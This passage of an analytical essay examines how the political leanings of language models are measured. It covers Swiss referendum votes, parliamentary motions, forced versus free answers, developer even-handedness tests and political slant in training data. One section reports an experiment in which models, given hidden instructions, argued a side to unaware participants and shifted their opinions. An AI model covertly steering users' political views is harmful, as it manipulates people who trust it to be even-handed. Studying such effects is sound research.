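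Grok 4.1 Fast is the exception. Its conservative answers outnumbered its liberal ones by 12.5 points on surveillance and privacy, and by 5.7 points on war and the military, where all the other models leaned liberal. But on criminal justice, Grok was about as liberal as the most liberal models. These leanings would partly cancel out on Smartvote's law-and-order axis, which combines surveillance, the army and criminal penalties.

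Overall, 13.4 per cent of Grok's answers were conservative, but about a third of those came from requests for alternative histories involving the Nazis, which have little to do with present-day policy.

The judges are the weak point of this test. They agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.38. Aldahoul and colleagues write that the judges came from laboratories that supplied none of the five newer models, but Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and one of those models. The third judge came from OpenAI, whose models wrote the original answers. Language models may also be biased in what they rate as neutral. Such a bias would affect comparisons between topics less than the overall lean, unless it also varies by topic.

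### Less left-wing, or right-wing?

Several comparisons show models to be less left-wing on security than on welfare, though this doesn't necessarily make them right-wing on security. In the European data, models take their weakest stance on security, and it is one of the few areas where they don't differ significantly from Swiss parliamentarians. In the American survey, 36 models are to the left of strong Democrats on government spending and 32 on climate, but only 16 on policing.

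Right-wing positions on security are much less common. They appear in the larger models in the 2024 study, in five of the 39 models on the American policing questions, and in Grok's free answers on surveillance and war. The high scores on guns and policing in the 2024 survey may be another example, but only if policing contributed to them.

The age of the models can't explain all of this difference, because GPT-3.5 appears in both groups of studies. It supported law and order on the European statements but scored −0.52 on the American policing questions, well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The two groups of studies used different questions, and they may also have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated several times.

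Most of the European law-and-order statements are proposals to give the state more power, for example through surveillance. At least two of the American policing questions are about proposals to restrain the police, one by ending the supply of surplus military equipment and the other by creating a national register of officers investigated for misconduct. A model that tends to approve of any reasonable-sounding reform would therefore appear right-wing on the European statements and left-wing on the American questions. Asking the same models both sets of questions, with each proposal also worded in reverse, would show whether this happened with GPT-3.5.

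## Stated principles compared with votes on real proposals

A model can look left-wing when asked about a goal and centrist when asked about a law that pursues it. Someone who supports renewable energy can still reject an energy bill because of its cost or timetable. Domain profiles rest mostly on questionnaires, so they may be a poor guide to how a model would judge actual legislation.

### Forty-eight Swiss votes

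Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year. Before each vote, the government sends them a booklet with a summary, background information, arguments from both sides and its own recommendation. For *The Invisible Coalition Partner*, Barmettler (2026) gave the texts for 48 votes to nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and told them to answer only "yes" or "no". The votes took place between March 2021 and February 2025 and covered subjects such as taxes, health insurance, energy and immigration.

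Each model received every proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three levels of detail: the summary alone, the summary with background, and the full text with the arguments. That made 5,184 requests. The main analysis uses the German summaries and covers eight models. It excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro because that model declined to answer almost all of the short German prompts.

Barmettler then calculated how often each model's vote matched the official recommendations of six parties. He ordered the parties from left to right (Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals, Centre, FDP, SVP) and computed, for each model, the rank correlation between a party's place in this order and the model's agreement with it. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means it rises. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the Smartvote questionnaire and +0.34 on the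 votes.

Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party on the votes, so the positive correlation doesn't mean that they voted with the right. A rank correlation is a poor measure of agreement that peaks in the middle. With only six parties, it also has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of the eight models reached that on the votes. The left's advantage did disappear. On the questionnaire, the models were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre, while on the votes they were 22 points closer to the Centre. Claude was the most stable, with the Green Liberals as its closest party both times.

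All eight correlations moved in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models. This is good evidence for these 48 proposals but weaker evidence about referendums in general, because the test doesn't account for the possibility that other proposals would have divided the parties differently.

Barmettler also found that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the votes (rho = −0.25, p = 0.55). But the test could easily have missed a real link. With only eight models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.74 to be significant. The models also varied little on the questionnaire, where they agreed with one another more (92.3 per cent) than politicians from the same party did (88.6 per cent).

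### A vote on border protection

One of the 48 votes concerned both migration and security. In May 2022, the Swiss decided whether to contribute more to Frontex, the European Union's border agency. The Social Democrats and the Greens recommended a no, while the Centre and the FDP recommended a yes. The government warned that Switzerland could lose its membership of the Schengen area if voters rejected the proposal, and 71.5 per cent approved it. Barmettler's tables contain only totals, but they show that GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of every vote in which the winning side got more than 60 per cent, so it must have voted yes, against the recommendation of the two left-wing parties.

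A model with a pro-Schengen stance would answer no to Smartvote's question about leaving Schengen, as the left usually does. In the Frontex vote, the same stance is a reason to answer yes, which puts the model at odds with the left.

A change in party agreement does not prove that a model contradicts its principles. To show a contradiction, researchers would have to pair each bill with a general question about the same goal and compare the answers. Barmettler's questionnaire and votes are not paired this way, so part of the shift may come from differences in subject matter.

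### Do the models prefer the status quo?

Barmettler's main explanation is that models become cautious when they face a concrete decision. *CogBias* (2026) defines status quo bias as a preference for the current state over the alternatives, and distinguishes it from omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. Either bias could lead a model to vote no.

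Caution about change can look like a political leaning because the left proposes change more often. Barmettler classed 23 of the proposals as progressive, 17 as conservative and eight as mixed. If the right always opposed the left, a model that rejected every proposal would side with the left on the 17 conservative ones and with the right on the 23 progressive ones. It would therefore appear to lean right without having any political preference.

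Two models came close to this. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 21 of the 23 progressive ones and 16 of the 17 conservative ones. Mistral Large voted no on 40, including 18 progressive and 15 conservative proposals. These figures fit an aversion to change much better than a left-wing or right-wing outlook. But of the other six models, four voted yes on 45 to 50 per cent of the proposals, DeepSeek on 54 per cent and Llama on 65 per cent. A general habit of rejecting change can't explain why the left lost its advantage with models that approved about half of the proposals.

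A no vote can change the status quo. In the Frontex vote, yes was arguably the cautious answer. The Covid-19 Act was already in force when the Swiss voted on it, so a no would have ended existing measures.

The preference for "no" might also have little to do with policy. A model that answers "no" to a yes/no question may be rejecting the proposal, but it may also favour the word "no" or the position of that option in the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects by giving ten leading models 20 moral dilemmas in several formats. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Huang also reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and in some versions replaced them with neutral labels such as A and B.

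On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. It had no significant tendency to reject the action itself. In a Swiss referendum, these biases would look like opposition to change. Huang tested no models from xAI or Mistral, so the finding is a possible explanation for their votes but not direct evidence. Barmettler never reworded the questions so that "yes" meant rejecting the proposal. If he had, a model biased towards the status quo would mostly have answered "yes", while one biased towards the word "no" would have kept answering "no".

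The published percentages rule out a purely mechanical voting habit. The yes votes and success rates of GPT-5.4, Grok and Mistral fit only one set of totals, in which voters accepted 22 of the 48 proposals, including all three that Grok approved and all eight that Mistral approved. If Mistral had picked its eight at random, the chance that voters had accepted all of them would be less than one in a thousand. The content of the proposals, or a memory of the results, must have influenced the models' few yes votes.

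### Memory, answer scales and government texts

Most of the votes took place before the models' release, and the prompts included each vote's title and date, so the models may have remembered the results. The evidence of this is strongest for GPT-5.4 and Claude, which matched 47 and 46 of the 48 outcomes. Each matched the outcome in 12 of the 13 votes in which the winning side got less than 55 per cent. An independent judgement would have little reason to agree with the majority so consistently in such close votes. The other six models matched between five and nine of these 13 outcomes.

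One of Barmettler's two arguments against the idea that models remembered the results is that they did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release. But the figures he gives are for Command A, whose success rate fell from 80 to 75 per cent, and Llama, whose rate fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent. Each had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the rate by 12.5 points, and neither is the model most likely to have remembered the results.

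A model that reproduces every referendum result agrees with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side. Parties near the centre tend to win Swiss referendums, so such a model will look centrist. His other argument, that even perfect memory couldn't explain the shift because knowing the result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with, is therefore mistaken. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude are very weak evidence of how these models would vote on a new proposal.

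The change of answer scale is a smaller problem. The questionnaire allowed four answers, and Barmettler scored agreement by the squared distance between them. A "rather no" from the model and a "yes" from a politician counted as 44 per cent agreement, whereas opposite votes in a referendum counted as zero. This is partly why average agreement fell from 83.6 per cent on the questionnaire to 62.5 per cent on the referendums. Barmettler argues that a coarser scale would flatten the differences between parties without reversing their order. This is generally right, though a model with many mild answers could change position when it has to choose a side. Reducing the questionnaire answers to yes and no would test this directly.

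The votes also probably did not introduce arguments that the questionnaire had left out. The questionnaire prompts included both sides' arguments, while the main voting test used only the summaries. When Barmettler added the background and the full arguments, between 81 and 96 per cent of each model's votes stayed the same across all three levels of detail.

The source of the texts may matter more. The government writes the booklets, and its recommendations are usually close to the political centre. DeepSeek agreed with the government on 89 per cent of the votes, but Grok did so on only 48 per cent. With the full text, Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6 to 25 per cent, and all seven changes in its position were towards the government's recommendation. Seven changes are too few to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the idea that official texts move models towards the official view.

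### The same vote in another language

A Swiss voter can ask a model about a referendum in any of four languages, and some models' answers change with the language. The table shows how often each model voted yes on the summaries, how often it gave the same answer in all four languages, and how often its vote in German matched the referendum result.

| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same in all four | Matched result |
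|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83% | 85% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81% | 70% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% | 71% |

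The two models that were most consistent across languages also matched the results best. Remembering the results could explain both, since a remembered result is the same in every language. Grok's 83 per cent consistency is less impressive because it votes no almost every time. Even if its answers in the four languages were unrelated, they would all match on about 61 per cent of the votes.

Mistral's swing weakens the status quo explanation for that model, because a real preference for existing law should not disappear when the questions are in Romansh. Mistral declined 20 of the 48 Romansh questions, but even if all 20 counted as no, it would have voted yes on about 48 per cent. Grok's answers fit the explanation better, since it mostly voted no in all four languages.

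The models don't seem to adopt the views of each language's speakers. French- and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the differences between the models' French and German answers did not match those between the cantons. The Romansh results are an extreme case, because only about 60,000 people speak the language and models have seen little text in it.

Such swings can distort some parts of a domain profile but not others. Suppose a model answers yes as often as Mistral did, regardless of content. On the law-and-order statements from the 2024 study, most of which call for stricter measures, its plain average would be −0.31 at the German rate and +0.30 at the Romansh rate. On migration, where the statements are evenly balanced, it would score zero at both rates. Its stance would seem to change on crime but not on migration, although only its rate of yes answers had changed.

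Language can also affect the content of longer answers. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had four models write texts such as letters, reports and novel plots on 60 political issues, in English and in Chinese. Another model classified the stance of each text. On average, the stance depended slightly more on the language of the prompt than on whether the model came from the United States or China.

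The effect of language depended on the subject. On issues concerning China, 10.9 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's English texts were entirely favourable, compared with 30.2 per cent of its Chinese texts. For GPT-4o mini, the shares were 6.0 and 22.1 per cent. On many issues concerning the United States, the model's origin mattered more than the language. A profile measured in one language may therefore carry over to another language well in some domains and badly in others, and foreign policy is an obvious risk.

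### Votes in three parliaments

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* also uses real proposals but still places models left of centre. It covers 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian motions and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary initiatives. The models received only the operative clauses, which state what should happen, and answered "for" or "against". They could also abstain on the Spanish initiatives. The study left out the preambles because their persuasive language might influence the answers.

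The researchers placed the language models using ratings from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which scores parties separately on economic and social questions. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each party's two ratings from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. When they tested the method by leaving out one party at a time, it accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

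The models' economic and social scores place them near different Dutch parties. On economics, they score about the same as the social-liberal D66, the green and social-democratic alliance GroenLinks-PvdA and the pro-European party Volt. On social questions, where low scores are progressive, these parties score about 1 to 2 and the models score 5 to 6, closer to DENK and the Christian parties ChristenUnie and CDA. The study's summary calls the models' social values liberal and progressive in all three countries, but that description doesn't fit well with a score in the middle of the scale.

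Part of this moderation may come from the method. If a model's votes follow no party's pattern, the prediction tends to place it between the parties, much as it would a model with moderate views. Most of the models were small, and several were unsure of their answers. Comparing votes directly shows the overall lean more clearly. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right.

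The Swiss and parliamentary findings can both be right because the studies tested different models on different kinds of proposals. The parliamentary study used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, while Barmettler used leading models from 2025 and 2026. A motion is often just a request to the government, so its operative clause resembles a questionnaire statement. A referendum decides on a whole law or constitutional amendment, and the models in the Swiss study read the government's account of it. The placements are also closer than "left" and "centre" suggest, since a model close to D66 on economics and to the Christian parties on social questions isn't far from the middle.

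Leaving out the context also causes problems. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) asked six models for the reasons behind 15 Romanian law proposals, and the models made up plausible reasons for the politically unusual ones.

American results also differ between survey questions and bills. Aldahoul and colleagues told models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of the House of Representatives. Every model had been on the Democratic side on the survey questions, but their votes on the bills ranged across nearly the whole distance between the parties. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills but among the most liberal on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. The models had answered the survey as voters but voted on the bills as legislators, so the difference can't be attributed to the concrete proposals alone.

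A model's tendency to answer yes or no could push the European results in opposite directions. In Switzerland, frequent no votes move a model away from the left, which recommends yes more often. In a parliament where left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones, a tendency to answer "for" moves a model towards the left. The overall pattern in the parliamentary study held when the answer words and their order were changed, but a model that tends to approve of any motion would also pass that test. Reversing the content of the motions would show how much of the agreement with the left depends on what the motions propose.

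## What forced answers show about models that decline to take sides

The referendum results exclude models that declined to vote. When people ask about politics in their own words, many assistants set out both sides or decline to give a view, but most domain profiles come from prompts that allow only a one-word answer. A finding such as "larger models favour law and order" therefore describes how the models answer when they have to choose.

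*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) was an early criticism of such tests. Barmettler cites it for the finding that a model's answers shift with the prompt, which would make its score on the Political Compass Test an unreliable measure of its politics. The reliability tests of Ceron and colleagues deal with part of this problem by discarding answers that change with the wording. But their prompts offered no neutral option, so they can't show what a model would do if it were free not to answer.

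### Models that don't pick an option

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest current case of a model that declines to take sides. It gave Barmettler no usable answer to 56 of the 67 Smartvote questions (83.6 per cent). On the referendums, it gave no usable vote for 98 per cent of the short German summaries and 54 per cent of the short Romansh ones. The figure fell to 13 per cent when the prompt contained the full text of the booklet.

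Longer texts had the opposite effect on Grok 4.20. It failed to give a usable vote on 22 to 27 per cent of the longer German prompts and 50 to 73 per cent of the longer French ones, but on fewer than 9 per cent of the other prompts. There is therefore no single rate at which a model declines political questions.

These figures may also include replies that most people wouldn't call refusals. Barmettler's program searched each referendum reply for a "yes" or "no" and counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refused. It would therefore count a careful account of both sides, which is useful to a voter, as a refusal just like "I can't help with that".

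Aldahoul and colleagues varied the role they gave the models. They reworded the instruction to answer as a US voter, and also repeated the survey questions with no role and with a request to answer "as an LLM". Without the voter role, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7, the same as for the rewordings, so the political pattern does not come from pretending to be a voter.

Asking models to answer as language models was more disruptive, and several refused to take a position. Among those that still answered most questions, average agreement with the original answers stayed above 0.6. These averages leave out ten of the 43 models, which took a stance on fewer than half of the questions under at least one version of the prompt. The check is good evidence that models that answer do so similarly across roles. It provides little evidence about those ten, whose profiles may describe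 an imaginary American voter rather than how the assistant replies when someone asks for its own view.

### How refusals distort a profile

Refusals would do little harm if spread evenly over the questionnaire, but there are reasons to expect them to cluster by topic. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has used in training since early 2024. One is to discuss different perspectives without taking sides on controversial subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration. If a model learns this habit more firmly for immigration than for pensions, its profile will be missing more answers on immigration.

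Suppose a questionnaire has 12 questions each on welfare, the environment, and law and order. When forced to answer, a model takes the left-wing side on every welfare and environment question (scored −1) and the right-wing side on every law-and-order question (scored +1). When allowed to decline, it answers only two of the 12 law-and-order questions. Its welfare and environment scores stay at −1, but the other results depend on how the researcher treats the ten refusals.

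| Treatment of the refusals | Law and order | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt forces an answer | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| The researcher leaves them out | +1.00, from two answers | −0.85 |
| The researcher counts them as neutral | +0.17 | −0.61 |

Leaving the refusals out makes the model look much further left overall, because it removes most of the right-wing answers. Counting the refusals as neutral makes the model look nearly undecided on law and order, although it gave no neutral answer. Averaging the three domain scores instead of the 36 questions brings the overall result back to −0.33, but a third of that result then depends on two answers, which may also be unusual. For example, a model that would split six to six on law and order if forced to answer could decline every contentious question, agree that the police need better equipment, and score +1.

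Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the Smartvote questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the rest, he replaced each missing answer with 50, a midpoint that politicians could not choose. When he repeated the analysis with each of the four real answer values instead, the models he kept were still significantly to the left of parliament as a group, so that overall result does not depend on the choice of 50.

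A model's score in a single policy area could be based on no answers, because the model could miss 16 of the 67 questions and stay in the sample. With about five questions per category, that would be enough to leave three categories without any answers. The most useful entry for such a category is the number of questions the model declined, because a score calculated from invented midpoints would hide those refusals.

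### What users see instead

A forced answer and a free reply are connected by a simple product:

share of replies that support a policy = share that take a side × share of those that support it

Suppose a model takes a side in 20 per cent of its free replies on a policy, and supports the policy in 90 per cent of those. Users then see support in 18 per cent of replies, opposition in 2 per cent and no side in 80 per cent. If the model chooses sides in the same way when forced to answer, it will support the policy in 90 per cent of forced replies. The 18 and 90 per cent figures can both be correct, but only the second makes the model appear to favour the policy. Whether forcing an answer changes which side the model takes needs testing for each model.

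On the American survey's gun-control questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly to the right of the average strong Republican. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave it real users' political questions, the judges classed 79.6 per cent of its answers as neutral, 17.6 per cent as liberal and 2.8 per cent as conservative. The users' questions covered many subjects besides guns, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a reader couldn't have inferred the survey score from those conversations.

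Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a much larger test of free writing before Sweden's 2026 election. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. They classified each of the roughly 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party, and most were near the middle of Swedish politics.

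Even in free writing, a middle position can come from firm answers that cancel each other out. For GPT, neutrality is the better explanation, since most of its texts were neutral and balanced. A profile by subject matters most for Grok, because it deviated significantly from the other models on migration, crime and gender. Domain profiles are therefore still needed when models answer freely, though the free answers suggest that many profiles would be flatter than the forced ones.

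Neutral wording doesn't guarantee neutral content. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports an audit of 160 American users' own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms. Participants asked identical questions about candidates, the government and how to vote, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges found an outright voting recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

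With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly through changes in emphasis. The results are preliminary and the shift is small, but it means that a Democrat and a Republican can get slightly different slants from the same model. A questionnaire sent to a model without user history can't detect this difference.

Users also notice slant when models answer freely. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral. This suggests that a product's political stance depends partly on who writes its instructions, so a profile measured without them may not describe the product.

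### How developers test for even-handedness

Two large developers have published tests that avoid forced choices, and neither test measures whether a model is left-wing or right-wing. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for instance, the user calls border policy racist in one prompt and calls for the army to stop an invasion in another.

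OpenAI's GPT-5 then grades the replies on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a valid reason.

The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the worst case, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. The models were least objective on strongly charged liberal prompts.

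OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 per cent of political responses could show bias under the same estimate.

Anthropic instead uses pairs of prompts that make equivalent requests for opposing political sides, such as a persuasive essay on the Democrats' health policy and its counterpart for the other side. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and a Claude model judges whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they mention opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

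In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 and GPT-5 scored 89. Llama 4 scored only 66 per cent and also refused most often, at 9 per cent.

Replies that decline to take sides are also hard to grade. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's verdicts with GPT-5's on a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when a reply merely said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, but Claude did not. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether an empty but neutral reply counts as even-handed.

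Anthropic still uses the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 per cent without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that in October Anthropic gave three Claude 5.5 models a score of 99 per cent.

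The site also ran its own 36 pairs, with a judge from another company. Two of those Claude models passed between 34 and 36 of them. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, since 34 passes out of 36 fits any true rate from about 82 to 98 per cent.

### Can opposite leans cancel out?

Neither test's score shows which side a reply favours, so opposite leans on welfare and crime can't cancel out as they can on a left-right scale. OpenAI's grader adds penalty points for favouring either side. Anthropic marks each pair as a pass or a fail, using a probability of 0.5 as the cut-off, and reports the percentage that pass, so a pair that favours the left on welfare and one that favours the right on crime both count as failures.

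The score can't distinguish a model that leans left in one domain and right in another from one that leans left in both. OpenAI and Anthropic don't break their published scores down by topic. OpenAI reports them by type of bias and by the slant of the prompt. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's improvement to two types of task, humorous stories that argue a position and requests to convince the user of one. Those categories don't show whether the failures concerned policing, taxes or abortion.

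Averages over many topics can also hide a strong lean on a few. With 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each topic has nine pairs on average. A score of 98.3 per cent means about 23 pairs failed, so a model could treat the two sides unequally in every pair on two topics and still get that score. On OpenAI's scale, a bias score of 0.6 on five crime-related topics out of 100 would add only 0.03 to the average.

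Anthropic's yes/no cut-off can also miss a slight but consistent preference for one side, because a pair of replies passes whenever the grader considers it more likely even-handed than not. Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions, so researchers could score each domain separately and record which side got the better reply. The results would show how a model's leanings differ between domains without relying on forced answers.

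A test based on essays could give a different result from a questionnaire without either being wrong. A model can write equally good essays for and against longer prison sentences and still choose "support" every time it has to pick one word.

### Do measured stances influence users?

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the stances they measured affect people. They recruited 1,523 Americans and showed each of them four policy proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For most proposals, participants discussed the subject with a language model for three minutes before choosing "support" or "oppose".

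The researchers used their own domain profiles to pick some of the most conservative and some of the most liberal models on each subject. On immigration, for example, GLM 5 Turbo and Claude 4.5 Haiku were on the conservative side, and Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 120B were on the liberal side. In some conversations, a hidden instruction told the model to argue for the side its profile had placed it on. In others, it was told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. For comparison, some participants talked to a model that presented both sides, and others had no conversation.

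| Comparison | Shift towards the model's measured side |
|---|---|
| All conversations together | +3.5 percentage points |
| Models behaving naturally | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Instructed models compared with natural ones | +10.6 points |

The average of 3.5 points is larger than typical estimates for a campaign advertisement, but it combines two very different groups of conversations, those in which the model had a hidden instruction and those in which it did not. The figures are consistent with roughly a third of the conversations having the instruction, and a different share would have produced a different average. For models without the instruction, the confidence interval excludes even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

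One explanation for the null result is that the models' forced-choice stances hardly appeared in natural conversation. These conversations ended on the model's measured side 50 per cent of the time, which is what chance would produce if every conversation had to end on one side or the other. The figure was 60 per cent when the model was instructed to argue for that side. If this explanation is right, the null result doesn't show that people resist these stances when they hear them.

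The large effect of instructed models isn't strong evidence that the profile matters either. The instruction always matched the model's measured side, so the experiment can't show whether a model argues better for that side than for the opposite one. Whoever writes the hidden instruction may matter far more than the model's answers to a questionnaire. By subject, the pooled effect was strongest on taxes and not statistically significant on policing, where the models' forced answers varied most.

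A right-wing score on law and order is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will push people who chat with it towards harsher policing. The experiment measured opinions immediately after one short conversation, so small effects could still build up over months of use. A forced-choice profile matters more in practice when software is set up to get a verdict from a model, for instance to sort petitions into "support" and "reject", because people then act on the one-word answer.

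## Why the lean differs from one domain to another

The same training produces a model's answers on welfare and on policing. If those answers lean in different directions, or by very different amounts, either training shaped them differently on the two subjects or the questions produce the difference. The possible causes in training are the text the base model learns from and the later tuning that turns it into an assistant.

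### Political text in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues looked for political content in the data used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The main OLMo 3 dataset alone takes up about four terabytes, so they randomly sampled 500,000 documents from it and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They left out collections of code and mathematics, then removed texts that weren't in English.

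Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labeled a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one labeled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label counted. Most documents were labeled neutral, usually because they had nothing to do with politics.

| Dataset | Use | Slanted documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
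|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of pre-training | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pre-training | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, first tuning stage | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, second tuning stage | 2.3% | 4.46 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier misses more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones. In a test on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, it found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. It also wrongly classified 14 per cent of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. Since well over 90 per cent of the training documents are neutral, even a much lower error rate would add many unpolitical texts to the left and right counts.

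As a check, the researchers counted documents from well-known American news outlets and found that 80 to 86 per cent came from left-leaning ones. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79 per cent) counted as left-leaning, and the check covered only documents that the classifier had already marked as slanted. The direction of the imbalance is probably right, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios.

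A general surplus of left-leaning text could explain why models lean left, but not why they lean further left on some subjects than on others. The mix of left- and right-leaning text would also have to vary by subject, and there are signs that it does. Left-leaning documents often covered minority rights, renewable energy, affordable housing and gender equality. Right-leaning ones focused more on markets, taxation, Christianity, gun laws and law enforcement. Training data drawn from this material would contain a fair amount of conservative writing about the police and much less about renewable energy.

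### Do models follow the text in each domain?

To compare the text with the models, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini classify the documents' stances in the eight policy domains. They scored each dataset in each domain much as they had scored the models' answers, with supporting and opposing documents in place of "agree" and "disagree".

All six datasets leaned left in all eight domains, including law and order, where opposing documents outnumbered supporting ones. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the correlation between the model's stances and those in its data averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after the first tuning stage.

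This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and the 95 per cent interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The researchers also didn't change the data to see whether the model changed with it, and they say the result isn't causal.

A less obvious problem is that the correlation depends on how the domains are named. Four of the names describe left-wing goals and four describe right-wing ones. If the text and the model both lean left everywhere, both have positive scores in the first group and negative scores in the second, which produces a high correlation by itself. In this invented example, the model leans furthest left exactly where the text leans least:

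| Domain | Text, lean to the left | Model, lean to the left | Text, score as named | Model, score as named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Liberal economic policy | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The correlation is −1 if every score measures the lean to the left, and +0.92 if the scores follow the names of the domains.

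The effect is large in the real data too. Based on the published document counts, the stances in OLMo's main pre-training data and in its example answers correlate at 0.93 when each domain is scored in the direction its name suggests, but at only 0.45 when every domain is scored in the left-wing direction. (The table labels these columns with the names of OLMo 2's datasets, so the figures may belong to the earlier version.) With eight points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Recalculating the 0.88 correlation between the models and the text in the same way requires the models' exact scores, which the paper shows only in a chart. Until then, the 0.88 mainly shows that the text and the models both lean left in most domains. It doesn't show that a model leans further left where its training text does, which would explain why the lean differs between domains.

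### The weak signal on law and order

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues give law and order as an example of a domain where the text and the models do match in strength of stance. They report that the stance on law and order is the weakest in every dataset except the preference data, and very weak in every model except Pythia.

Their own counts support this only in part. In RefinedWeb, the stance on law and order is −0.13, but the one on restrictive migration is even weaker, at −0.09. Yet Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, opposes restrictive migration more clearly than it takes either side on law and order. The preference data doesn't fit well either. It has a significantly stronger stance against law and order than the pre-training data, yet OLMo 3 has hardly any stance on the issue after training on it.

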